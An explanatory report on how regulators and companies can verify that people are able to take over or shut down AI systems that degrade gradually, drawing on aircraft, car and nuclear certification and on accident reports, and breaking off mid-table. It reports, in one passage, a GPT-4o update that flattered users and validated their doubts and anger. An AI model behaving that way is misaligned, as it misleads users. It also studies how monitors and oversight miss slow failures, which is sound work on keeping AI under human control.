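# Verifying that humans can take over or shut down AI systems that degrade gradually

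## What it means to be able to intervene, and why speed of failure matters

Takeover and shutdown are safeguards for automated systems. In a takeover, a person starts doing the system's task. In a shutdown, someone stops all or part of the system, whether or not a person then does its task. Laws and safety standards increasingly require one or both for artificial intelligence (AI), and a regulator, an auditor or the company itself must then verify that a person could intervene. The difficulty of verifying this depends heavily on how the system fails.

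When an autopilot suddenly rolls an aircraft, the pilots feel the roll, see the horizon tilt and disconnect the autopilot within seconds. A model that sorts insurance claims, passing some straight to payment and sending others to a clinician, might instead degrade gradually, with its error rate rising from 2% to 3% over some months. Staff can switch it off as easily as the pilots can disconnect the autopilot, but nothing in their ordinary work gives them a reason to. With 10,000 claims a month, the model misroutes 300 instead of 200, and the extra 100 look just like the mistakes it always made. Models of this kind are in use. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter of the billing company Ensemble Health Partners describes how health insurers' software determines which requests a clinician reviews.

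The rolling aircraft gives a fast failure signal, meaning an alarm, motion or visible error that reveals a fault soon enough for a person to act before serious harm. The claims model shows gradual degradation, in which the decline is too slow, or the errors too thinly spread or too plausible, to give such a signal.

### Ways to intervene

A person can also intervene on a single output without taking over the system or shutting it down. An override blocks or replaces the output before it takes effect, and a reversal undoes it afterwards. For example, a supervisor overrides the model by moving a claim from the payment queue to a clinician, and reverses its decision by recovering a payment already made. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act lists overriding, reversing and stopping separately.

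Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, illustrates finer gradations of control with a car that parks itself. A driver who sees a group of small children coming can pause the manoeuvre until they have passed. The driver can also take the wheel for a while, or change the distance at which the car turns, to keep it off the soil around a tree. When a system makes decisions about individual cases, a person can similarly reject a decision, modify it, or change a threshold for that case. Herrmann uses "intervention" only for temporary changes after which the automation resumes, which distinguishes it from an emergency stop. The milder options matter for gradual degradation because an overseer who only suspects a problem may be willing to restrict a system but not to stop it.

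*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a rule that a person must approve each decision from a right of veto, under which the system carries on unless the person acts. This distinction bears more directly on verification because takeover and shutdown work like vetoes, so the system continues if nobody notices the fault. The paper also separates real-time from delayed intervention by whether the person can act before the output takes effect, however long that takes. A reviewer can still override a batch of decisions held for weekly review, but can only reverse a payment that left the bank a second ago.

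### Oversight and control

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how management research and AI policy use the words "oversight" and "control", and found that writers often treat them as the same thing. They propose a distinction in which control is operational, acting before or during use to prevent failure. Oversight happens after the event, or at the level of policy and governance, and works through detection, remedy and incentives. Oversight meant to prevent harm therefore needs a control to act through. For example, an anomaly detector that alerts a person can prevent harm only if that person can then intervene in the system.

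In the claims office, the monthly audit is oversight and the off switch is control. A company can have both and still be unable to intervene, for instance if the audit results go to a compliance team and the engineers who operate the switch never read them.

Manheim and Homewood admit that the boundary is partly a matter of description. Managers can present a production line with human inspectors as an automated line under oversight, or as one larger system that includes people. Baum and Laux use "human oversight" more broadly. For them, an overseer is someone who is systematically prepared to both watch and intervene, and is in a position to do so. That usage fits takeover and shutdown better, because the same person often has to watch and intervene. It also requires more than a job title, so someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judgement does not qualify.

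### From fault to safe state

Any proof that a person can intervene must cover a chain of six links. The table describes each link for the two examples, using invented details.

| Link | Autopilot that rolls the aircraft | Claims model that declines |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A motor drives the control surfaces to one side | Clinics change their forms and the model misreads them |
| Observable sign | The aircraft banks | Nothing odd in any single claim; a higher error rate in an audit |
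| Recognition | The pilot realises that the autopilot is at fault | An analyst concludes that the rise is real |
| Decision | Disconnect | Stop the model, restrict it or wait for more data |
| Action | Press the disconnect button | Send all claims to staff |
| Safe state | Level flight by hand | Staff keep up with the queue and reopen misrouted claims |

Safety engineering has exact terms for both ends of the chain from fault to failure. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, take their definition of a fault from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which defines it as an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. They add the assumption, mostly implicit in the standard, that faults are "discrete and distinguishable". A broken motor fits this assumption well, but a claims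 model whose components all work as designed while the claims themselves change fits it badly, because there may be no date on which the fault began.

Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. Whether a state qualifies depends on neighbouring systems. For example, a car that pulls over after a fault is safe only if other drivers adapt. Some systems have no safe state and must keep working through a fault, according to *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023). Stopping the claims model is harmless only if somebody can do its work, because otherwise patients have to wait.

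The middle links depend on people. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) tie an overseer's effectiveness to causal power, epistemic access (being able to know what the system is doing) and self-control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists these three conditions and a fourth, fitting intentions. Epistemic access applies to the sign and recognition links, causal power to the action link, and self-control and fitting intentions to the decision link.

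Recognising a problem and deciding whether to act on it are separate steps, although Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count the choice of whether to override as part of detecting an error. People can notice a problem and carry on. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Before the launch, some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI launched the update.

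### The time budget

The chain has to finish before serious harm occurs. As a sum:

*time to sign + recognition + reaction + recovery ≤ time to harm*

Time to sign and time to harm both start when the fault begins. Recognition ends when the person realises that action is needed. Reaction covers deciding and acting, and recovery lasts from the action to the safe state.

Suppose an autopilot fault would put an aircraft in a dangerous bank after 10 seconds. The pilot can feel the bank after 1 second, needs 2 more to realise that the autopilot is the cause, 1 to disconnect it and 4 to level the wings. That makes 8 seconds, with 2 to spare. If the pilot is reading a chart and takes 5 seconds to realise the cause, the total is 11 and the intervention fails even though the disconnect button works.

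Car engineers do the same calculation without a human operator. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) explains that, under ISO 26262, the time to detect a fault plus the time to react must be less than the "fault tolerant time interval", the time from the fault to the hazardous event. The reaction time runs until the car reaches its safe state, so it includes recovery. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) applies the scheme to networks of connected devices and defines the interval as the minimum time in which a fault could lead to a failure. The deadline is therefore based on the worst case, not the average.

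OpenAI took about five days from the start of the GPT-4o update's rollout to reverse it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025, and by Sunday it was clear to the company that something was wrong, so it took about three days for signs of the problem to appear and be recognised. Late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. It is hard to say whether five days was quick enough, because we don't know how long the update took to cause harm. A user who acted on bad advice on the first evening could have come to harm long before Sunday, while others may have met nothing worse than flattery.

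One of the main ways supervision fails, according to Manheim and Homewood, is that harm arrives before a person can understand and react. They ask developers to state the speed, severity and detectability of failure for each risk and each method of supervision. A draft European standard available from DIN, the German standards body, has a clause headed "Reaction timeframe" and another on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

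### Slow, diffuse and hard-to-detect failures

A slow failure worsens in steps so small that no single month stands out. Suppose the claims model's error rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point each month for ten months. In the first month it misroutes about 10 more claims than before, while chance alone typically moves the monthly count by about 14 in either direction. By the tenth month the extra errors add up to 550. The time to harm is unknown in a slow failure. Engineers can calculate the bank angle at which an aircraft is in danger, but nothing about claims makes an error rate of 2.5% serious if 2.4% is tolerable. Somebody has to set a limit beforehand, such as a harm budget, which caps the total excess harm that may accumulate before someone stops or corrects the system.

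In a diffuse failure, errors may be frequent or even obvious, but they are scattered over so many cases and people that each observer sees few of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) documents one case in detail. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the company's models, to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests. Some users had repeated trouble while others saw normal performance, and two other bugs added further symptoms. Complaints started in early August, but the company could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. It deployed a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. The time needed to recognise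 the failure was unknown, because nobody had enough of the early signs in one place.

A failure is hard to detect when the wrong output looks right. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a tool that collects medical records for disability claims and summarises them for human raters. A summary that omits a relevant record can read as smoothly as a complete one. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that in one 2025 case an appeals board found "significant discrepancies" between the automated summary and the veteran's treatment records. The VA tracks evidence-gathering errors only when a veteran appeals, and many never do, so there is no limit on how long errors in those claims can go unnoticed.

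The VA figures also show how long people can argue about whether a fault exists. The count of such errors rose from about 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to about 329,000 in 2026. The department denies that the tool causes errors and points to a fourfold increase in appeals. That increase could explain the higher count, but it does not by itself explain why the share of reviews that sent a decision back rose from 23% to 35%. A separate VA accuracy score was near 94% in April 2026, its highest in two years. The cause is still unclear because the published statistics do not separate human mistakes from automated ones.

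Real incidents mix these types. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that it was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, made on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April, each of which affected a different slice of traffic. The company's internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem. Each change was abrupt, but together they looked like a general decline. A failure that seems gradual from outside may therefore consist of several sudden faults, which a good record of changes could help trace.

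### Three levels of verification

An auditor can check that a control exists, that it works when pressed, or that someone will press it in time. These are different claims, and evidence for one is easily passed off as evidence for another.

It is easiest to check that an override or shutdown mechanism exists. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scheme for grading countries' policies, gives its top mark for override and shutdown to mechanisms that are comprehensive, accessible, robust and well documented. That is reasonable for grading policy texts, but having an off switch that met all four criteria would not stop the claims model's error rate from creeping up.

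Testing the control requires using it and measuring how long the system takes to reach its safe state. Recovery can be slow even when everyone agrees on the remedy. Anthropic deployed its routing fix on 4 September, but the rollout to Amazon's cloud platform did not finish until 18 September.

Whether someone will press the stop button in time depends on the overseer, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking this. A checklist contains items such as "there is a stop button" or a statement that the overseer has had adequate training. An empirical test puts overseers in front of the system for a set period and records whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Langer and colleagues accept that such tests are expensive, that results may not carry over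 from one workplace to another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them as software and staff change. They suggest using empirical tests where a checklist gives no clear answer. With gradual degradation, a checklist will usually give no clear answer, because every item on it can be true while the overseer has nothing to react to.

Manheim and Homewood offer a simple metric: coverage × detection × remediation. If reviewers look at 5% of the model's claims, catch 60% of the errors among them and fix 90% of those, they correct 2.7% of all errors. This is a very poor rate for overrides, but it may be good enough for deciding on a shutdown, because a small sample of errors can reveal a decline if somebody counts them and compares the count with earlier months.

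With the autopilot, a tester can introduce the roll and time the pilot's response. The claims model degrades gradually, so there is no clear point at which to start timing, and the tester must first establish what the overseer could have seen and when.

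## How takeover is certified in aircraft, cars and nuclear plants

Regulators of aircraft, cars and nuclear plants already verify takeover by timing it. Their tests differ mainly in who or what has to notice the fault. The autopilot test relies on the pilot to notice it, while the car rules require the vehicle to alert the driver and the nuclear rules start from a cue such as a control-room alarm.

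### Aircraft: insert a failure, then wait

The autopilot test comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (Advisory Circular 25.1329-1C, 2014) describes one acceptable way for manufacturers of transport aircraft to show that their autopilots comply with the regulations.

The manufacturer starts with a written analysis that lists the ways the autopilot could fail and classifies each by severity. If the manufacturer relies on the crew to keep a failure from getting worse, it has to state what would alert them, such as motion or a display, and how it assumes they would respond. Simulator sessions or test flights then check what analysis cannot establish, particularly whether pilots would recognise the failure.

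The test has four steps. First, the team introduces the failure with the aircraft at the weight, balance, flap setting, altitude, speed and thrust that make its effects worst. If the aircraft has automatic thrust control, the team switches it on or off, whichever makes the effects worse.

Next, the team determines the recognition point, which is when a pilot who cannot see outside can be expected to realise that they need to act. The cue can be a steep bank, a push in the seat or an alert, but movement of the control column or wheel is not enough on its own, presumably because a pilot whose hands are elsewhere might miss it. For an abrupt fault, the recognition point is normally at least 1 second after the failure, and a manufacturer must justify assuming a shorter delay.

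In climb, cruise, descent and holding, the test pilot must then wait 3 seconds after the recognition point before starting recovery. The wait is 1 second in manoeuvring flight and on approach, and there is none in the last part of a landing, below about 80 feet. The delays differ because the FAA ties reaction time to how attentive a pilot is likely to be in each phase. They also compensate for the test pilot knowing that a failure is coming, and so reacting faster than an airline pilot two hours into a cruise would.

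Finally, the pilot recovers by disconnecting the autopilot or overpowering it. The pilot must return the aircraft to a normal attitude manually, without dangerous manoeuvres or control forces above the regulatory limits. In tests that measure height loss, the pull-up may add only about 0.5 g, half the normal force of gravity, so that the pilot can't reduce the measured loss with a violent manoeuvre. In tests of manoeuvring flight, the bank angle may not exceed 60 degrees.

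The result can restrict how airlines use the autopilot. For an approach, the team plots how far the aircraft drops below its path before the recovery takes effect. It then derives a minimum height for using the autopilot by comparing this plot with a boundary that slopes 1 metre for every 29 metres along the ground and leaves an acceptable margin above obstacles. If the recovery is slow, the autopilot can still pass the test, but pilots may have to disconnect it earlier.

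#### Which failures need a flight test

A manufacturer does not have to demonstrate a failure in flight, however severe its effect, if it expects the failure to occur less than once in 10 million flight hours (10^-7 per hour). A fleet of 500 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would experience a failure at that rate about once every seven years. The manufacturer can still use analysis and simulation to examine rarer failures.

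The circular is stricter close to the ground. If a manufacturer wants pilots to be able to engage the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off, it should evaluate their ability to intervene in any failure more frequent than the threshold. It should do the same for any failure that would be hazardous or catastrophic if the pilots didn't intervene, even a very rare one.

The threshold assumes engineers can estimate how often each failure will happen. For a motor or a sensor, they can use records of past failures. It is hard to see where they would get a comparable estimate for an AI model whose performance declines because the cases it handles have changed.

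#### Hardover and slowover

The circular also separates faults by speed. In a hardover, a control or display quickly goes to its full displacement. In a slowover, it moves away from the correct value over a relatively long time, and a main concern is that the crew may be slow to recognise the fault.

Pilots can usually recognize a hardover from the motion of the aircraft. A slowover typically appears only as a deviation on an instrument, with no clear point at which a small deviation becomes noticeable. The circular therefore tells manufacturers to agree on recognition criteria with the FAA, and gives examples for each phase of flight.

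| Phase | Sign of a slowover that the test may assume | Wait after the recognition point |
|---|---|---|
| Climb and descent | A change in vertical speed, pitch, roll or heading | 3 seconds |
| Cruise, vertical drift | The altitude alert | 3 seconds |
| Cruise, lateral drift | Possibly none for a long time | 3 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance | A set displacement on the landing display: about one dot on its scale in a strong wind gradient, or less than half a dot in smooth air | 1 second |

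In its circular, the FAA warns that lateral drift in cruise "may go unrecognized for a significant period of time" unless the aircraft has a bank angle alert and the drift banks it steeply enough to trigger the alert. The FAA does not specify how long.

Much depends on that missing number. Suppose an aircraft is cruising at 900 km/h when a hardover starts to roll it at 5 degrees a second. The recognition point comes after 1 second and the pilot waits 3 more, so the recovery begins after 4 seconds, at a bank of 20 degrees. The prescribed wait accounts for three-quarters of that time.

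If a slowover turns the same aircraft by 1 degree a minute, the turn needs less than half a degree of bank, which nobody on board would feel. If the crew notices the wrong heading after 6 minutes, the aircraft is already about 4.7 km off track, and it drifts roughly another 80 metres during the 3-second wait. Halving the reaction time would reduce that drift by 40 metres. If the crew took 12 minutes to notice instead of 6, the aircraft would be almost 19 km off track.

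For a slowover, then, the test result depends almost entirely on the recognition criterion, a number that the manufacturer and the regulator have agreed on. They can base it on the altimeter and the course indicator, which compare the aircraft's position with a known path. These instruments act as a trusted reference, meaning a source of correct answers independent of the system, as long as the fault is not in a sensor that also feeds them. The test covers only faults in the guidance system and its connections, but an autopilot can also mask a slow change elsewhere, such as ice building up on the wings.

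### Cars: the vehicle asks the driver to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without input from the driver. They may operate at up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation does not rely on the driver to notice a fault, because the driver may be watching a film on the dashboard screen.

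The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to the regulation, which has been in force since January 2021. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a tracking page for car regulations, summarises four later supplements to the current version, and none of the summaries mentions a change to the takeover timings. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party considered in January 2026 whether to amend the regulation to fit new rules on automated driving systems.

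#### From the demand to a standstill

When the system cannot continue, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the reason is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. If the reason is unexpected, such as missing lane markings or a system failure, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

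The system keeps driving while it demands that the driver take over. Within 4 seconds it must escalate the warning and, unless the car is stationary, include a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibration. It also switches off any film or other distraction on the car's own screens. If the driver still does not take over, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand started, though it may begin at once after a severe failure. It turns on the hazard lights and stops the car, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². A car that can change lanes by itself may pull onto the hard shoulder.

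At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 seconds and about 160 metres. If the car does not slow down during the demand, it needs about 520 metres to stop without the driver's help, so it must issue the demand for a motorway exit at least that far ahead.

If the driver does not respond, the car shuts down, whereas a fault in an aircraft stays uncorrected if the pilot never recognises it. The car's safety therefore does not depend on human reaction time alone, and the approval process also has to establish that the system detects its own failures and that the car can stop safely. The 10 seconds do not include any time before the system detects the fault.

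#### Checking that the driver is available

The FAA assumes a level of attentiveness for each phase of flight, but the UN regulation requires the car to measure it. If the driver leaves the seat for more than 1 second or unbuckles the seat belt, the system issues a transition demand. It must also treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two different signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it has not, it gives a warning, and if the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

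Suppose a driver faints just after giving the required signs of being available. The system may take 30 seconds to treat the driver as unavailable, warn for 15 seconds, then issue a takeover demand and wait another 10 seconds. About 55 seconds could pass before the car begins to stop, even if the stopping manoeuvre starts at the earliest permitted moment.

When a driver responds to a takeover demand by taking hold of the wheel, the system must also confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This is good evidence that the driver is awake and looking, but weaker evidence that they understand the traffic, since someone can look at the road briefly without working out what is happening.

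#### How authorities approve the system

The approval authority first examines the manufacturer's documents, which include a list of the situations that lead to a transition demand. It then simulates a fault in at least one component by feeding in the signals that a broken unit would produce. The tests must cover aspects that affect how controllable the car is and what the driver is told. The regulation excludes tests of several simultaneous faults.

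On a test track, the authority checks manoeuvres such as stopping behind a stationary vehicle and reacting to a car that cuts in. Testers may also induce errors to check the transition demand and the minimum risk manoeuvre. On public roads, the system must be free of faults. The road test lasts at least 5 hours in heavy congestion and, if the system is designed for it, 10 hours in free-flowing traffic, or at least 16 hours in all. Testers override the system with the steering wheel, accelerator and brake during the road test. Simulation may support the track and road tests but cannot replace them.

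The track and road scenarios mainly test the car and do not require timing how a sample of ordinary drivers take over, though a manufacturer's own validation may include trials with real users. Sixteen hours on the road is also far too short to reveal a decline that takes months.

The regulation does deal with one kind of gradual degradation, sensor wear. The detection range has to allow for wear over the vehicle's lifetime, and the system must continuously check itself. For example, it can confirm that since the car started it has detected an object at least as far away as the range the manufacturer declared. A sensor that slowly loses range would eventually fail this check, which would trigger a transition demand. The method works because distance is easy to measure and the manufacturer has declared a limit. The check could miss a decline in how the software interprets sensor data, because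 the detection range might stay the same.

### Nuclear plants: time required against time available

The safety analysis of a nuclear plant sometimes relies on, or "credits", an operator doing something by hand, such as starting a pump, that an automatic system might otherwise do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts this if the plant's owner shows that operators can perform the action correctly and reliably in the time they have. Its criteria are in *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of its handbook for reviewers, the *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*. The handbook's index page lists the 2016 text as the latest version.

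The time available comes from an analysis of how the plant would respond to the event. Analysts estimate the time required by breaking the action into parts, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure, checking a valve and starting a pump, and estimating each one. They have to include time for diagnosis, communication and walking. They may count only on the alarms and controls that would still work during the event, and only on the minimum staff unless they can justify calling in others.

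The time available must exceed the time required by a margin that allows for uncertainty. One acceptable margin is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible mistake. If the difference between the two times is less than about 30 minutes, NRC staff look more closely, and the early checks of the estimate should use at least two methods. People who did not carry out the original analysis should do these checks.

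The final test takes place in a simulator that reproduces the plant's control room in real time. At an existing plant, every operating crew takes part. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available.

Suppose that operators have 25 minutes, analysts estimate that the action takes 14, and the margin is 8. The action passes on this estimate, because 14 + 8 = 22 minutes, which is less than 25. Five crews then take 10, 11, 12, 13 and 18 minutes in the simulator. Their average of 12.8 is better than the estimate, but the action fails because the slowest crew, which could be on duty when the event happens, needs 18 + 8 = 26 minutes. The owner must change the design or the procedure and test again, or consider automating the action.

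#### Feasible and reliable actions

The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide to actions outside the control room during fires, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones, a distinction that would be useful for any takeover test. An action is feasible if operators can complete it in the available time. It is reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly, under varying conditions and with a high success rate. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible.

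A fire drill cannot reproduce everything that might slow people down, so the guide calls for extra time to allow for problems such as smoke, a locked door, a stiff valve wheel or a colleague who is uncomfortable in breathing apparatus. Similarly, an office reviewer who catches faulty outputs during a quiet one-hour exercise might still miss them on a busy day.

The guide also separates reactive from preventive actions. For a reactive action, operators must notice an unwanted change in the plant and diagnose it. For a preventive action, they only need to know that there is a fire, and they then follow the procedure even if no equipment has shown signs of damage yet. This removes most of the recognition step, but some interventions turn out to be unnecessary.

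Times measured in one control room may not apply in another. The industry has its own standard for calculating and validating the time that manual actions need, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019). In its chapter, the NRC accepts an older edition's way of breaking down tasks, but cautions that the time intervals in that edition came from tests with analogue controls and may be inaccurate elsewhere.

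Even after a successful test, the NRC's approach is that the owner needs a long-term programme to monitor whether operators can still carry out the credited actions. Changes to equipment, procedures or training can all affect how well they perform. The owner need not repeat the full simulator test periodically.

The NRC's fire guide measures the available time from the cue for an action to the harmful consequence, while the time budget in the previous section starts earlier, when the fault begins. The two start at nearly the same time if an alarm sounds at once, but if there is no cue, the NRC's available time has no starting point.

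### When the assumed response was wrong: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In each case, a false reading from a single sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The autopilot test did not cover MCAS, because MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off, but its approval relied on the same kind of assumption about pilots.

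Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted MCAS movement, counter it at once with the control column and the trim, and if necessary follow a memorised procedure that cuts electrical power to the trim motor. It therefore classified the hazard in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this assumption in a September 2019 report.

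Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it had simulated only the tail's movement, not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, the failed sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to find the cause among several competing signs. MCAS could also activate again 5 seconds after a pilot had corrected it. In terms of the FAA's four steps, Boeing had inserted one effect of the fault instead of the fault itself, so it measured recognition under easier conditions than the crews faced.

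According to a 2020 report by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives, Boeing's internal documents listed a typical pilot response time of about 4 seconds and recorded that a response taking more than 10 seconds had been catastrophic in the simulator.

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut the power to the trim motor and reached their destination. By the NRC's definitions, recovery was feasible but not reliable. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand.

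The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to reassess the aircraft, considering every alert and indication that a failure could produce, and extend this requirement to other manufacturers' aircraft. It also asked the FAA to work with human factors experts to develop robust methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures. In addition, it called for standards for diagnostic tools that would help crews identify the failure behind a burst of alerts.

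The NTSB's criticism also applies to systems that degrade gradually, although their overseers are likely to have too few signs of a problem, whereas the MAX crews had too many. In both cases, a measured recognition time is good evidence only if the test reproduced what the person would actually see and hear.

### A fault, a sign and a clock

All three methods need a defined fault, a defined sign of that fault and a way to time the response. Engineers have to describe the fault before anyone can insert or simulate it. Testers use the sign to determine when a person, or the car, could be expected to notice the fault, and they use the timing to check whether the rest of the response can be completed in the time left.

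In its staffing advice, the NRC describes slowly evolving scenarios as easier to deal with because the plant has time to call in more people. Operators are better off with a tank that leaks over several hours, while a gauge shows the level falling, than with a burst pipe. The aircraft that drifts sideways in cruise is a harder case because nothing draws the crew's attention to the drift, not because the drift is slow.

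A tester could make the claims model in the previous section misroute an extra 1% of claims and time the human response, but would have no recognition point or deadline to compare that time with.

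## How slow failures stay hidden

People can miss a slow failure even when there is plenty of evidence of it. Reports on two transport accidents and two AI products describe how this happened. In one accident, an autopilot compensated for ice on the wings. In the other, a ship's position alarm relied on the same faulty estimate as its navigation system. One chatbot's bad responses were too scattered to stand out from ordinary complaints, and users of another chatbot liked an update that had made it worse.

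### A controller compensates until it no longer can

On 9 January 1997, Comair flight 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 propeller aircraft, was approaching Detroit in snow and cloud with its autopilot on. A thin, rough layer of ice formed on its wings. The aircraft had deicing boots, rubber strips along the front edges of the wings that inflate to crack the ice, but the airline told pilots in its manual to wait until the ice was about half an inch thick. According to the NTSB's *Comair Findings*, the pilots left the boots off, probably because they noticed little or no ice.

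The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, a review of the accident, reconstructs what followed. Air traffic controllers asked the crew to slow down in stages, from 190 knots to 170 and then 150, and to turn left at 4,000 feet. The aircraft banked left. As the bank passed 23 degrees, the autopilot turned the control wheel right to counter the roll, but the bank kept steepening. The engines were gaining power, the right more than the left, which also tends to roll an aircraft left. With the bank beyond 45 degrees and the speed down to 146 knots, the stall warning shook the control column and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft rolled rapidly to 140 degrees, almost upside down, and dived into a field, killing all 29 people on board.

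Ice adds drag, so an aircraft has to fly with its nose higher to maintain altitude, which brings the wings closer to a stall. An autopilot set to hold altitude makes this correction automatically. The altimeter shows what the crew expects while the margin before a stall shrinks, and the signs of trouble are in the pitch, the wheel position and the airspeed. Comair's manual described an unexplained loss of 10 to 15 knots as a good indicator of ice, but on this approach the crew was slowing down on purpose, so a loss of speed caused by ice would have been hard to distinguish from the intended one.

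The disconnection was unmistakable, but by then the crew had almost no time left. The stall warning also came late because it was not adjusted for ice, which makes a wing stall at a higher speed.

The autopilot's corrections help explain why the pilots had so little warning, but the autopilot was not the official cause of the accident. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) attributes the accident to the FAA's failure to set adequate icing standards, ensure that US airlines adopted an approved deicing procedure, and require adequate minimum speeds in ice. It lists the crew's decision to fly slowly in icing conditions with the flaps retracted as a contributing factor.

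EMB-120s had six similar incidents between 1989 and 1995. Over Nevada in 1994, for example, the pilots checked the wings and propellers and saw no significant ice. Moments later the stall warning went off in a turn, with the autopilot on. In December 1995 Comair sent its pilots a memo that set a minimum speed of 160 knots in ice. It also told them to use the autopilot only in a mode that holds airspeed, in which the aircraft descends if it cannot maintain its speed. The autopilot still compensates in this mode, but the pilots can see the loss of performance on the altimeter. A later bulletin did not repeat the blanket 160-knot minimum. Three months after it was issued, flight 3272 was slowing to 150 knots with its autopilot holding altitude.

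According to the FAA's 2014 circular on autopilot approval, continued use of the autopilot may mask the effect of ice. After the Comair crash, the NTSB asked for an audible alert whenever pitch or bank exceeds what the autopilot can command. In 2001 Brazil, where Embraer builds its aircraft, banned the use of the EMB-120's autopilot in icing conditions, then allowed it again on aircraft with a low-speed alarm. The FAA required ice detectors and a low-speed alarm. The problem isn't limited to ice. An FAA research team found that pilots often failed to recognise automation failures that changed the flight path only subtly, according to AIN's news report *FAA issues revised autopilot standards*.

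Software that retries or repairs bad outputs can hide a decline, and so can people. If clerks quietly correct a claims model's mistakes before they take effect, the final error rate can stay at 2% while the number of corrections doubles, and only someone who counts the corrections would see the decline.

### The reference drifts with the system

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot used positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the antenna cable had separated from its connector, and that the receiver first lost its signal at 12:52 as a result, then lost it for good at about 13:11.

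The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. This method does not correct for sideways drift. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark, because the designers expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank data or an unchanging position. The autopilot therefore treated the estimates as satellite positions.

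An east-north-easterly wind pushed the ship off course by an average of about half a nautical mile an hour. The ship ran aground near Nantucket Island at 22:25 on 10 June, about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. According to the times in the log, the ship had sailed on estimated positions for about 33 hours, although the NTSB wrote that the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours.

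To catch this kind of error, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm on the bridge if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed data, the two positions were practically identical, so the alarm stayed silent while the real error grew to more than 150 times that limit. Earlier, briefer GPS failures had set off the alarm, so the officers had reason to take its silence as a sign that the GPS was working.

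The crew had many other ways to check the ship's position.

| Check | Independent of the GPS receiver? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | No | Officers copied them from the GPS display, so they matched the planned route |
| Map on the radar screen | No | It showed the ship within 200 metres of its route |
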